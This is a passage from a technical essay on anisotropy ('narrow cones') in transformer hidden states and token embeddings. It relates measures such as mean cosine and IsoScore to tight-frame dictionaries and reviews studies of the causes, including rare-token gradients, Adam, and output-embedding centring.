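The covariance matrix leaves out the average vector, which largely determines the mean cosine. For example, in a tight dictionary of 24,576 directions, one feature with direction w₀ might be active on every token with strength 20, while each token also has about 50 active features of strength 1 that differ from token to token. We assume that the active directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

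The squared length of a hidden state is then about 20² + 50 = 450. Two hidden states have the always-on feature in common and almost nothing else, since two random choices of 50 features out of 24,575 share only 0.1 features on average. Their inner product is about 400, so the mean cosine is about

400/450 ≈ 0.89

This would normally pass for an extremely narrow cone. The dictionary is exactly tight, and its own mean cosine is at most 0.0013.

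Subtracting the mean removes almost all of the cone. The always-on feature has zero variance, so it drops out of WDWᵀ. If the other features all have the same variance, the covariance matrix is a multiple of F − w₀w₀ᵀ, and the variance along w₀ is 31/32 of the variance in any orthogonal direction. The hidden states then form an almost round cloud centred far from the origin.

That result depends on the always-on feature having a constant strength. Suppose its strength instead varies around 20 with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary feature is active on about one token in 500, so its variance is about 0.002, and all the ordinary features together give each direction a variance of about 0.065. The variance along w₀ is then about 1.06, roughly 16 times as large as in other directions. Subtracting the average no longer makes the cloud round, even though the dictionary is still tight.

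Hidden states can have a noticeable mean cosine even without such a dominant feature. Take a tight frame with the largest permitted lean, in which every direction has a cosine of 0.036 with u. Let all features be equally common, with about 50 of them active at strength 1. Their small components along u add up to 50/√768 ≈ 1.8 on a typical token, while the rest of the hidden state has a squared length of about 50. This gives a mean cosine of about

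1.8² / (1.8² + 50) ≈ 0.06

which is almost fifty times the mean cosine of the dictionary. If the frame is balanced, the effect disappears. Heineken and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every coefficient of a balanced frame leaves the resulting vector unchanged, because the extra terms add up to zero. With a balanced dictionary, the hidden states can have a mean offset only if some features are stronger on average than others.

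### A round cloud from an uneven dictionary

Isotropic hidden states do not imply that the dictionary is a tight frame either. The unit vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) do not form a tight frame, because their frame operator has eigenvalues 1.72 and 1.28. But if the three features have variances of 0.56, 1 and 1, the variance of the hidden states is 0.56 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.28 along the first axis and 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 along the second, so the hidden states are isotropic.

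The discrepancy can be far larger. Suppose a dictionary for 768 dimensions has 100 nearly identical vectors along the first axis and one vector along each of the other 767. Its tightness ratio is about 89. If each of the 100 near-duplicates has variance 1/100 and every other feature has variance 1, the covariance matrix is almost exactly the identity. An SAE could learn a dictionary somewhat like this, since Shi and colleagues list splitting one feature into several among the method's known failures.

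Multiplying each wᵢ by its standard deviation σᵢ gives a set of vectors whose frame operator is WDWᵀ. An uneven dictionary can therefore produce an isotropic cloud exactly when some rescaling of its vectors gives a tight frame. In *Scalable Frames*, Kutyniok (2012) calls frames with this property scalable.

Some dictionaries cannot be scaled into a tight frame. The fan of three colour vectors cannot, because all its vectors lie within 10 degrees of one axis, and in the plane any spread of less than 45 degrees from an axis is too narrow. Exact scalability is also fragile. Okoudjou reports that if n is smaller than d(d + 1)/2, an arbitrarily small change to the vectors can destroy it. For d = 768 the threshold is 295,296, far more than n = 24,576. A perfectly round cloud from an uneven dictionary would therefore be a remarkable coincidence unless training had adjusted the directions and the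 variances to each other, though an approximately round cloud is much easier to get.

All of this assumes that the strengths are independent. Without that assumption, we can infer almost nothing about the dictionary from the cloud of hidden states. For any W that spans the space, the strengths f = WᵀF⁻¹h reproduce every hidden state exactly. Most of these strengths would be non-zero on every token, and many would be negative, so they would make poor features. But we need some assumption about the strengths, such as independence or sparsity, to connect the shape of the cloud with the shape of the dictionary at all.

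### A cone that hides a tight frame

If the feature directions themselves have a high mean cosine, they do not form a unit-norm tight frame, though the reason may be rather superficial.

Choose one direction u in 768 dimensions. In the 767 dimensions perpendicular to it, choose a balanced tight frame of unit vectors v₁ to vₙ. Such frames are easy to make. One way is to take any tight frame of 12,288 unit vectors and add the opposite of each. Then define the feature directions as

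wᵢ = (u + vᵢ)/√2

Each wᵢ has length 1, with half of its squared length on u and half on vᵢ. All the vectors lie at 45 degrees to u. Their frame operator is half the sum of the terms

uuᵀ + uvᵢᵀ + vᵢuᵀ + vᵢvᵢᵀ

The two mixed terms disappear from the sum because the vᵢ add up to zero. What remains is

F = (n/2)uuᵀ + (n/1534)P

where P is the projection onto the 767 other dimensions. For n = 24,576, the eigenvalue is 12,288 along u and about 16 everywhere else, compared with 32 for a tight frame. The tightness ratio is 12,288/32 = 384. The mean cosine is 1/2, so 384 is also exactly the minimum that the formula dc requires.

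The wᵢ fail to form a tight frame only because of u, one direction out of 768. Removing the u component from every vector leaves vᵢ/√2, and rescaling to length 1 restores the tight frame of the vᵢ. Subtracting the average of the wᵢ, which is u/√2, has the same effect.

The cone also violates the weaker claim that the dictionary splits into tight frames on perpendicular subspaces. That claim requires every feature direction to be an eigenvector of F (the spectral localisation of Ivanov and colleagues). Here F stretches the part of wᵢ along u 767 times as much as the rest, so no wᵢ is an eigenvector. The fractional dimensionalities show how far the dictionary is from saturation. Each direction gets a coverage of

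wᵢᵀFwᵢ = ½ × 12,288 + ½ × 16 ≈ 6,152

and so has Dᵢ ≈ 1/6,152. All 24,576 fractions together add up to about 4.0, although a saturated dictionary would reach 768. After the removal of u, they add up to 767, the maximum for the remaining space.

Putting a smaller share a of the squared length on u widens the cone. The mean cosine is then a, the tightness ratio is 768a (for a ≥ 1/768), and the fractions add up to 1/(a² + (1 − a)²/767).

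| Share of squared length on u | Mean cosine | Tightness ratio | Sum of the fractions Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/768 | 0.0013 | 1 | 768 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 7.7 | 726 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 76.8 | 90 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 384 | 4.0 |

With a share of 1/768, the vectors form an exactly tight frame with the largest possible lean. When the share is 1%, the tightness ratio is 7.7, but the fractions still add up to 95% of their maximum.

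Whether the shared direction is harmful depends on how the model reads its features. With a tied readout, interference is severe because the mean squared cosine of the 45-degree cone is about 0.25, some 200 times the Welch floor. But a later layer can read feature i with √2vᵢ instead of wᵢ. Since √2vᵢ·wⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ, this gives the same readings as the hidden tight frame. The only drawback is that the longer reading vectors double the variance that noise in the hidden state adds to the readings.

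The measure that Borobia and colleagues use does not register the cone at all. They prove that the interference under the best linear readout reaches the Welch floor exactly when all features have the same leverage, wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. In the cone, each leverage is

½ × 2/n + ½ × 1534/n = 768/n

so the dictionary sits exactly on the floor with a tightness ratio of 384. The reason is that leverage does not change when one stretches or squeezes the whole space along some direction. Results based on this measure can show that some features are harder to isolate than others, but they cannot settle whether a dictionary is tight.

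One can test whether a single direction accounts for a real dictionary's anisotropy by removing that direction and measuring again. Heineken and colleagues recall that projecting a tight frame onto a subspace gives a tight frame for that subspace, with the same constant. A tight frame therefore stays tight when directions are removed, apart from small changes if one rescales the shortened vectors to length 1, although the removal can also leave a tight frame where the original vectors did not form one, as it does in the cone. So a dictionary that remains far from tight after the removal was not tight before it.

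A positive result is weaker evidence the more directions one has to remove. If only one dimension is left, any set with at least one nonzero vector is a tight frame.

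## Measuring the narrow cone in hidden states

To test for a narrow cone, a researcher runs a model on some text, collects the hidden states from one layer and summarizes their arrangement as a single number. Different choices of text, layer or summary measure can give very different numbers for the same model.

### Which hidden states to compare

The measured anisotropy depends on the layer, because every layer adds something to the residual stream and the spread can change sharply from one layer to the next. It also depends on whether the hidden states are taken from the residual stream or after the normalisation layer that follows. Dividing each vector by its length doesn't change the cosines, but the normalisation layer's learned scale can change them greatly. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the learned scale shrinks the first coordinate by a factor of ten,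 they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The residual stream can thus contain a cone that is absent from the input to the next attention sublayer.

Some researchers sample random tokens from a corpus, some take only the last token of each prompt, and others average over all the tokens of a sentence. Averaging narrows the cone, because it cancels most of the differences between tokens and keeps what they share. If single tokens have a mean cosine of 0.5, averages of 20 independent tokens have a mean cosine of about 0.95.

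The last choice is whether to subtract the average hidden state before measuring anisotropy. Researchers usually leave it in when they compute the mean cosine, but measures based on the covariance matrix always remove it.

### Mean cosine, variance shares and IsoScore

For N hidden states, the mean cosine is

(the sum of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all i ≠ j) / (N(N − 1))

although most researchers estimate it from a random sample of pairs. If N is large, it equals the squared length of the average of the normalised vectors hᵢ/‖hᵢ‖, by the same identity that limits the mean cosine of a dictionary.

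*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) compares cosines found in transformers with those between random vectors from an isotropic normal distribution. The random cosines shrink as the dimension grows. In 768 dimensions, only about one random pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.06, so even a mean cosine of 0.2 clearly indicates anisotropy.

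The other measures use the eigenvalues v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_d of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal components. The share of variance in the top k components is

(v₁ + … + v_k) / (v₁ + … + v_d)

and equals k/d for an isotropic cloud. Some researchers turn this around and report how many components they need to reach a fixed share, such as 98%. Either way the result depends on an arbitrary cut-off, and it does not show how evenly the variance is spread on either side of it.

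Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a measure that needs no cut-off. They rescale the list of eigenvalues v to length √d and compute its distance from the list (1, 1, …, 1), which represents perfect isotropy:

δ = ‖√d · v/‖v‖ − (1, …, 1)‖ / √(2(d − √d))

The final score is

IsoScore = ((d − δ²(d − √d))² − d) / (d(d − 1))

This is simpler than it looks. Let r = (v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²), a quantity known as the participation ratio. Multiplying out the distance gives δ²(d − √d) = d − √(dr), and most of the formula cancels:

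IsoScore = (r − 1) / (d − 1)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, then r = k. The score is therefore roughly the fraction of dimensions across which the cloud is evenly spread. It ranges from 0 for a line to 1 for an isotropic cloud.

Four points in the plane show how mean cosine and covariance-based measures can give different results. The points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form a round cloud. Adding (10, 0) to each point moves the cloud into a narrow cone but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Multiplying the first coordinate of the original points by ten stretches the cloud almost into a line, but the mean cosine stays the same.

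| Cloud | Mean cosine | Variance in the top component | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | −0.33 | 50% | 1 |
| Shifted by (10, 0) | 0.99 | 50% | 1 |
| Stretched tenfold | −0.33 | 99% | 0.02 |

IsoScore also has weaknesses. A single strong direction can push it close to zero even when the rest of the variance is spread evenly. If one of 768 directions has 10% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the score is 0.12. If that direction has half the variance, the score is 0.004.

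IsoScore is also too low when the sample is small, because the eigenvalues of a small sample are uneven by chance. With N samples from an isotropic normal distribution, the expected score is about N/(N + d). *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both mean cosine and IsoScore, and computes IsoScore from 5,000 token vectors. With that many vectors, a perfectly isotropic distribution in a model with d = 4,096 would score only about 0.55.

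### From GPT-2 to current models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) established the narrow cone by measuring hidden states in BERT and GPT-2, both 12-layer transformers, and ELMo, an older two-layer recurrent network. Ethayarajh used sentences from a semantic similarity benchmark because the same words appear there in many contexts. For each layer, he sampled 1,000 random word occurrences and computed the mean cosine similarity between their vectors without first subtracting the mean vector.

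In GPT-2 the mean cosine was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. A mean cosine of 0.6 corresponds to vectors about 39 degrees from a common axis, which is not a very narrow cone, while 0.99 corresponds to about 6 degrees. BERT and ELMo also tended to become more anisotropic in higher layers, though BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds its vectors from a word's letters without any context, was not anisotropic.

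Ethayarajh used these numbers mainly as a baseline. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word suggests that context hardly affects the word's representation if random words have a cosine of 0, but not if they have a cosine of 0.99. After subtracting the baseline, Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's representations of words in the same sentence were hardly more similar to one another than those of random words.

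Rudman and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer analysis with IsoScore and got a different result. All the models they tested, including BERT and GPT-2, scored below 0.18 in every layer, but later layers did not score significantly lower than earlier ones. By their estimate, the point clouds in GPT and GPT-2 used less than one dimension evenly, which is possible only if a single direction accounts for more than half of the variance.

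Rudman and colleagues also found much lower mean cosines than earlier studies, and suggest that those studies sampled too few pairs. Small samples are unlikely to explain a large difference, because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts or the choice of words are a more plausible explanation.

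Their objection to Biś and colleagues (2021), who reported that hidden states become almost perfectly isotropic once their average is subtracted, is stronger. Rudman and colleagues show that the measure behind this result gives a nearly perfect score to any data with an average of zero. Subtracting the average removes GPT-2's mean offset but leaves its IsoScore low, because IsoScore doesn't depend on the offset.

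More recent models differ greatly in how much of their anisotropy is an offset. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They give the mean cosine of random hidden states and the number of principal components needed for 98% of the variance:

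| Model | Mean cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same mean cosine, and both have 4,096-dimensional hidden states. OPT's hidden states scatter over most of these dimensions around an average far from the origin, while about 98% of the variance in Qwen3's lies in a plane. When Holmström and colleagues removed Qwen3's top two components, what remained was considerably more isotropic and contained most of the information about which language a sentence was in.

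The choice of tokens can matter just as much. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and recorded hidden states only at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. IsoScore rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle or later, and then fell abruptly from one layer to the next (between layers 23 and 24 in Qwen3-8B). At the same point, the hidden states separated into clusters, one for each answer letter. Preventing the drop significantly reduced accuracy, so this anisotropy seems to be part of how the models choose an answer.

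### The dispute over the cause

The training loss keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in a shared direction, and an early explanation from Biś and colleagues was that this produces the common offset. Godey and colleagues tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their input vocabulary. All of these models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. So were most transformers for speech and images, and in the speech models every layer had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Most convolutional networks for images, which have no attention, were close to isotropic.

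Rare tokens therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the claim in the paper's title, that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention, is too strong, because in the paper's own data the image transformer MiT was isotropic and another, ViT, had a low mean cosine in all its layers. Ethayarajh's results for ELMo also weaken the claim, since a recurrent network without attention produced a cone too.

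To look for a mechanism, Godey and colleagues also fed random embeddings into an untrained transformer block, adding the same vector to all of them. Whatever the size of that vector, the outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs. This happens because attention computes weighted averages over the tokens of a text, and averaging reduces the differences between them.

Next they followed BERT models through training. To decide how strongly token i attends to token j, an attention head computes the inner product of a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kⱼ, then applies a softmax over all j. During training, the average query and the average key moved in parallel or opposite directions, the inner products grew, and attention became concentrated on fewer tokens. Godey and colleagues suggest that the shared movement helps to produce this concentration. But if k̄ is the average key, then

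qᵢ·kⱼ = qᵢ·k̄ + qᵢ·(kⱼ − k̄)

The first term is the same for every j, and adding a constant to all scores does not change the softmax. Aligning the two averages therefore makes the inner products larger without making attention more selective. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational.

They also argue that a mean offset cannot always explain the anisotropy, because in some models the mean cosine does not rise and fall with the length of the average hidden state. This does not follow, because the mean cosine depends on how long the average is relative to the individual hidden states. If the average has length 5, the mean cosine is about 0.7 when the hidden states have length 6, but only 0.01 when they have length 50.

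Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, come closer to an experiment on attention. They compared a small Llama model, whose tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, with a version whose tokens can also attend to later ones. The mean cosine between random words was higher in every layer of the second version. However, that version had also been trained further on a different task, which may have caused some or all of the increase.

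In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) took the opposite position to Godey and colleagues. They found the Pythia models far less anisotropic than other transformers. Since Pythia uses attention in every layer, attention does not inevitably produce a narrow cone.

Attention may still make uneven hidden states more likely. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared transformers with state-space models, which replace attention with a fixed-size recurrent state updated token by token. They paired Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B, and collected about 500,000 hidden states from each model on the same kind of text. Both transformers had much lower IsoScores than their state-space counterparts and a much larger share of variance in the top component. In Jamba2, a hybrid model, that share jumped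 after each attention layer and declined over the following Mamba layers.

The hybrid model is the best evidence so far that attention contributes to anisotropy, because both kinds of layer work on the same residual stream. This evidence is consistent with Machina and Mercer, since Pythia can be less anisotropic than other transformers and still more anisotropic than Mamba. However, IsoScore and the variance share ignore a mean offset, so the evidence concerns uneven variance rather than the cone itself.

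Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also trained simple classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the hidden states. Removing the top components reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both kinds of model, so the transformers' dominant direction does not seem to contain an unusual share of this information.

Some representations in state-space models are also anisotropic. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, measured the recurrent state of Mamba-130M after it had read a whole sentence and found a mean cosine of 0.9999. This state is a different vector from the hidden state in the residual stream. When they averaged token outputs over each sentence, the mean cosine was 0.45 across ten unrelated sentences but 0.997 across 1,500 pairs from a similarity benchmark. Many of the benchmark pairs have similar meanings, which may explain part of the gap.

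*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of anisotropy in training instead of the architecture. It assumes that the vectors near any given point lie close to a curved surface. A small step of size t along the surface moves a vector by about t within the tangent plane at that point, but only by about t² out of it. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products with its input vectors, so the updates are about t times as large outside the plane as within it. Directions within the tangent plane get most of the training signal and grow, which strengthens the signal further. Frequent tokens should show the effect most clearly because their vectors vary least.

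In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens did move less during training, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the average position. In EuroBERT the relationship was weak or absent. Bernas and colleagues then tested ten models, using the main directions of variation in early hidden states as a stand-in for the plane. Early in training, gradients were often at least ten times as strong along these directions as along others, and the effect usually weakened later.

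This test is less demanding than it sounds because the gradients are built from the same hidden states, so they will tend to be large wherever the hidden states vary a lot, whatever the reason. The result fits a feedback loop that preserves anisotropy, but it does not show what started the loop. It also provides little information about the mean offset, because Bernas and colleagues subtract the average before computing these gradients.

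### Inferring the dictionary from the cloud

Most of these studies measured hidden states, whose average and covariance matrix (WDWᵀ for independent features) depend on both the feature strengths and the dictionary W. Mean cosine mostly reflects the average, while IsoScore and variance shares reflect the covariance matrix. Given an assumption about W, these measures constrain the possible feature strengths.

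A tight dictionary could produce the cone observed in OPT-6.7B with a single always-on feature, as in the earlier example, if that feature's squared strength were about 99 times the squared length of the rest of the hidden state. The variance could still be spread over thousands of dimensions, as it is in the model.

The hidden states of Qwen3-8B are harder to reconcile with a tight frame. Their top two principal components account for 98% of the variance, so the first accounts for at least 49%. Suppose the dictionary is a tight frame of 131,072 unit vectors, or 32 per dimension. The squared cosines between the feature directions and the top component then add up to 32, so at most 128 features can have a squared cosine of 1/4 or more. Every other feature contributes less than a quarter of its variance to that component. For the component to reach 49%, these features, at most about 0.1% of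 the dictionary, must have at least 32% of the total feature variance. A single feature that is active on every token but varies greatly in strength could supply that share.

Isotropy depends on which features a prompt activates and how strongly. Coskun and colleagues compared the same two layers within each model across different tasks and prompt formats, and found that the size of the drop in IsoScore varied with the accuracy of the answers. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, as did any feature dictionary that belongs to them, so neither can explain the differences in isotropy.

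## Testing token embeddings and the output matrix

The output matrix allows a more direct comparison than hidden states do. Its rows are the vectors wᵢ of the n vocabulary tokens, and token i gets the score wᵢ·h from the last hidden state h. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treat every token as a feature and wᵢ as its direction. They report that the overlaps between these directions shrink with model width roughly as they would in an ETF. Other researchers have found the same kind of vectors in a narrow cone. These vectors do not change from text to text, so there are no feature strengths to separate from the dictionary, and the two reports can be checked against each other.

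Many models use the same matrix for the input embeddings and the output, a practice known as weight tying. In these models, a cone in the token embeddings is also a cone in the output matrix.

### Why rare tokens drift the same way

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019), Gao, He and colleagues trained a translation transformer with tied embeddings and found that almost all pairs of token vectors had positive cosine similarity. Their explanation starts from the gradient of the training loss.

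If the next token in a text is t, the loss is −log pₜ, where

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / (exp(w₁·h) + … + exp(wₙ·h))

The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's output vector wₜ is −(1 − pₜ)h, where h is the hidden state and pₜ is the probability the model assigns to that token. For any other token i, the gradient is pᵢh. Training moves each vector against its gradient, so it pulls wₜ towards h and pushes every other token's vector away from h.

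A frequent token receives enough pulls to offset the pushes. A rare token receives almost nothing but pushes, and its vector moves along

−(the sum of pᵢh over the training texts)

Most of this sum would cancel if the hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, but when they have a mean offset, the pushes add up in much the same direction for every rare token. A cone in the last hidden states can therefore create a second cone in the output matrix, pointing the opposite way.

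Gao and colleagues make this precise for a token that never appears in the training data, with all other parameters held fixed. If some direction v has a negative inner product with every hidden state, moving the token's vector along v always lowers the loss, so the vector grows without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region containing them all) does not include the origin. For example, v = (−1, 0) works for the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1).

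LayerNorm almost guarantees this condition. Before it applies its learned scale g and shift b, its output has coordinates that add up to zero. Every last hidden state therefore satisfies

h₁/g₁ + … + h_d/g_d = b₁/g₁ + … + b_d/g_d

where the right-hand side is the same for all tokens. Unless this constant happens to be zero, either (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d) or its negative has a negative inner product with every hidden state. The constant may be tiny, though, so the theorem doesn't show how quickly the vectors drift or how narrow their cone becomes. RMSNorm offers no such guarantee, because it skips the subtraction and usually has no shift.

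Rare tokens do occasionally appear in training text, but Gao and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, the best vector for a sufficiently rare token is close to the one it would have if the texts containing it were left out of training. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same texts, so their vectors should end up close together.

GPT-2 small shows signs of this push. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the model's output vectors have an average cosine of −0.225 with the shift b of the final LayerNorm, which is part of every final hidden state. For comparison, the cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions is typically only about 0.036 in magnitude.

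### How Adam moves the average

Biś and colleagues (2021) called the shared push the common enemy effect. They argued that it shifts the token vectors together, away from the origin, and leaves them spread almost evenly around their new centre. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that something is missing from this account. For a single text, the gradients of all n tokens add up to

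(p₁ + … + pₙ − 1)h = 0

so the one pull exactly balances the many pushes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for every token. With SGD, the gradients from the output side therefore cannot move the average output vector at all, however far individual vectors travel.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that for a token's vector this running average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam magnifies its gradients about 100 times as much.

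Adam's rescaling can stop the updates from summing to zero. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. SGD moves their vectors in proportion to 0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, where h is the hidden state, and these moves sum to zero. If Adam magnifies the second step by a factor of 2 and the third by a factor of 5, the moves become 0.5h, −0.6h and −h. They sum to −1.1h, so the average vector moves in the opposite direction to the hidden state. Over many texts, these movements accumulate only if the hidden states share a direction, so the Adam account still needs the offset in Gao's account.

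To test the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed the optimiser for the token vectors and left it alone for the rest of the model. Their variant, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's running average with the mean over the whole vocabulary, which gives all tokens the same step size. They also tried SGD with momentum. These are the results for a model with 125 million parameters, GPT-2's architecture and 20 billion training tokens:

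| Optimiser for token vectors | Length of the average vector ÷ average length | Smallest ÷ largest singular value | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.82 | 0.3% | 3.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 1.7% | 2.97 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.02 | 7.4% | 3.00 |

If the vectors all had the same length, their mean cosine would be the square of the first ratio, about 0.67 for Adam and 0.0009 for Coupled Adam. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing one part of the optimiser removed nearly all of the offset. Removing the offset did not make the model worse.

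Coupled Adam fixed the problem less completely in larger models. In models with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the first ratio was 0.41 with Adam and still 0.14 with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, because the gradients that reach a shared matrix through the input side need not add up to zero, but they did not test this.

### Removing the offset from the output matrix

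Adding the same vector v to every row of the output matrix changes the score of token i from wᵢ·h to wᵢ·h + v·h. The extra term does not depend on i. In the softmax it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(v·h), which cancels:

exp(wᵢ·h + v·h) / (the sum of exp(wⱼ·h + v·h) over all j) = pᵢ

The model's predictions are therefore the same for every v. Setting v to minus the average row removes the mean offset. A matrix whose rows lie in a narrow cone thus gives the same predictions as its centred version, so the offset of an output matrix can't be used to judge how well the model tells tokens apart.

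Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) state in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that centring the output embeddings makes the average score zero and leaves the standard deviation of the scores unchanged.

With tied embeddings, subtracting the average row from the output matrix also changes the vectors that the first layer receives. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, so adding the average row to every position vector restores the original input. Models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys have no position vectors to adjust. A researcher who only wants to study the output geometry can still centre a copy of the matrix and keep the original for the input.

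Tying also complicates the evidence from Gao and colleagues, who penalized the mean cosine similarity between token vectors in the training loss. This improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.0 points on the WikiText-2 benchmark. The smaller output offset cannot itself explain the improvement, because the offset does not affect the predictions. The penalty may have helped through the input embeddings or by changing the course of training.

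Capping the scores breaks the invariance even when the embedding and output matrices are not tied. Gemma 2 replaces each score l with 30 tanh(l/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Without the cap, a token with a score of 12 is 7.4 times as probable as one with a score of 10, and adding 40 to both scores doesn't change that ratio. With the cap, the ratio is 5.8, and adding 40 to both original scores reduces it to 1.3 because both capped scores are then close to 30.

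Some training methods are also sensitive to the offset. Z-loss penalises the square of log Z, where Z is the denominator of the softmax. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Bum Jun Kim, 2026) shows that adding a constant to all scores adds the same constant to log Z. Two matrices that make identical predictions can therefore receive different penalties and gradients. The penalty applies only during training, and the offset does not affect the trained model's predictions.

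The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers, and the rounding errors are largest for large scores. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one score of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but if rounding turns 128.5 into 128, the probability drops to 0.091. An offset that makes all the scores large can therefore destabilise training.

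They tested centring as a remedy for instability by subtracting the average row after every training step, in models with 16 to 221 million parameters and at seven learning rates. They measured instability as the loss's excess over its best value, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest model without tying, this average was 0.41 with no remedy, 0.11 with z-loss and 0.06 with centring. Centring also worked with tied embeddings. It changes the input there, but a model still in training can adapt. If anything, then, models train better without the offset.

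### Evidence for ETF-like geometry

Liu and colleagues downloaded the output matrices of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They scaled every row to length 1, without subtracting the average row, and computed the mean squared cosine over all pairs of rows. This mean roughly followed 1/d, where d is the width of the model. They described the data as quite noisy and did not fit a line.

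Liu and colleagues are interested in 1/d because of a toy network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. When this network represented many more features than it had dimensions, d, its loss fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. Most of the loss came from overlaps between the features with the longest vectors, and the mean squared cosine between those vectors was close to the Welch floor. Liu and colleagues then fitted the part of language models' loss that depends on width and found that it falls as d to the power −0.91, which they take as a sign that the same mechanism operates in language models.

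A mean squared cosine of 1/d is weak evidence for an equiangular tight frame (ETF) because random directions have the same mean. For GPT-2 small, with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, the Welch lower bound is only 1.5% below 1/d, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. A tight frame that is not equiangular would also reach this bound.

The spread of the absolute cosines is more informative, because they are all equal in an ETF. Liu and colleagues measured this spread in their toy networks. When feature frequencies were similar, the spread among the strongly represented features was much smaller than for random vectors, so training had produced something closer to an ETF. They do not report such a comparison for the language models, although they computed the variance of the absolute cosines as a step towards the mean square.

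The argument from overlaps to loss also has a gap. Liu and colleagues take a hidden state that points along wᵢ, expand the loss in powers of the overlaps and obtain a term proportional to their squares. The expansion assumes that the overlaps are small and nearly cancel on average, but neither holds if all the rows share an offset. The shared part raises all scores equally, so it does not affect the loss for that hidden state, but it still counts towards the mean squared cosine of the uncentred rows. It would be better to compare the loss with overlaps between centred rows.

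*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) used centred vectors, but measured hidden states. Wu and Papyan trained models of 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a synthetic set of simple children's stories. For each of 29,233 tokens, they computed a class mean by averaging the last hidden states at positions where that token was the correct next token. They then subtracted the global mean, as the definition of neural collapse requires. The models' widths, 64 to 1,024, were far too small for the class means to form a simplex ETF, but the means became more evenly spread over the sphere as models grew and trained for longer.

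Part of that trend would appear without any training, because the cosines between random pairs of directions have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. This falls from 0.125 in the narrowest of these models to 0.031 in the widest, so distances between random directions also become more uniform. The effect of longer training at a fixed width is better evidence that the models learn to spread the class means out.

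An even spread in the class means does not imply an even spread in the output vectors. Full neural collapse would also align the two sets, but Wu and Papyan found that this alignment did not grow with scale and only became more uniform across tokens.

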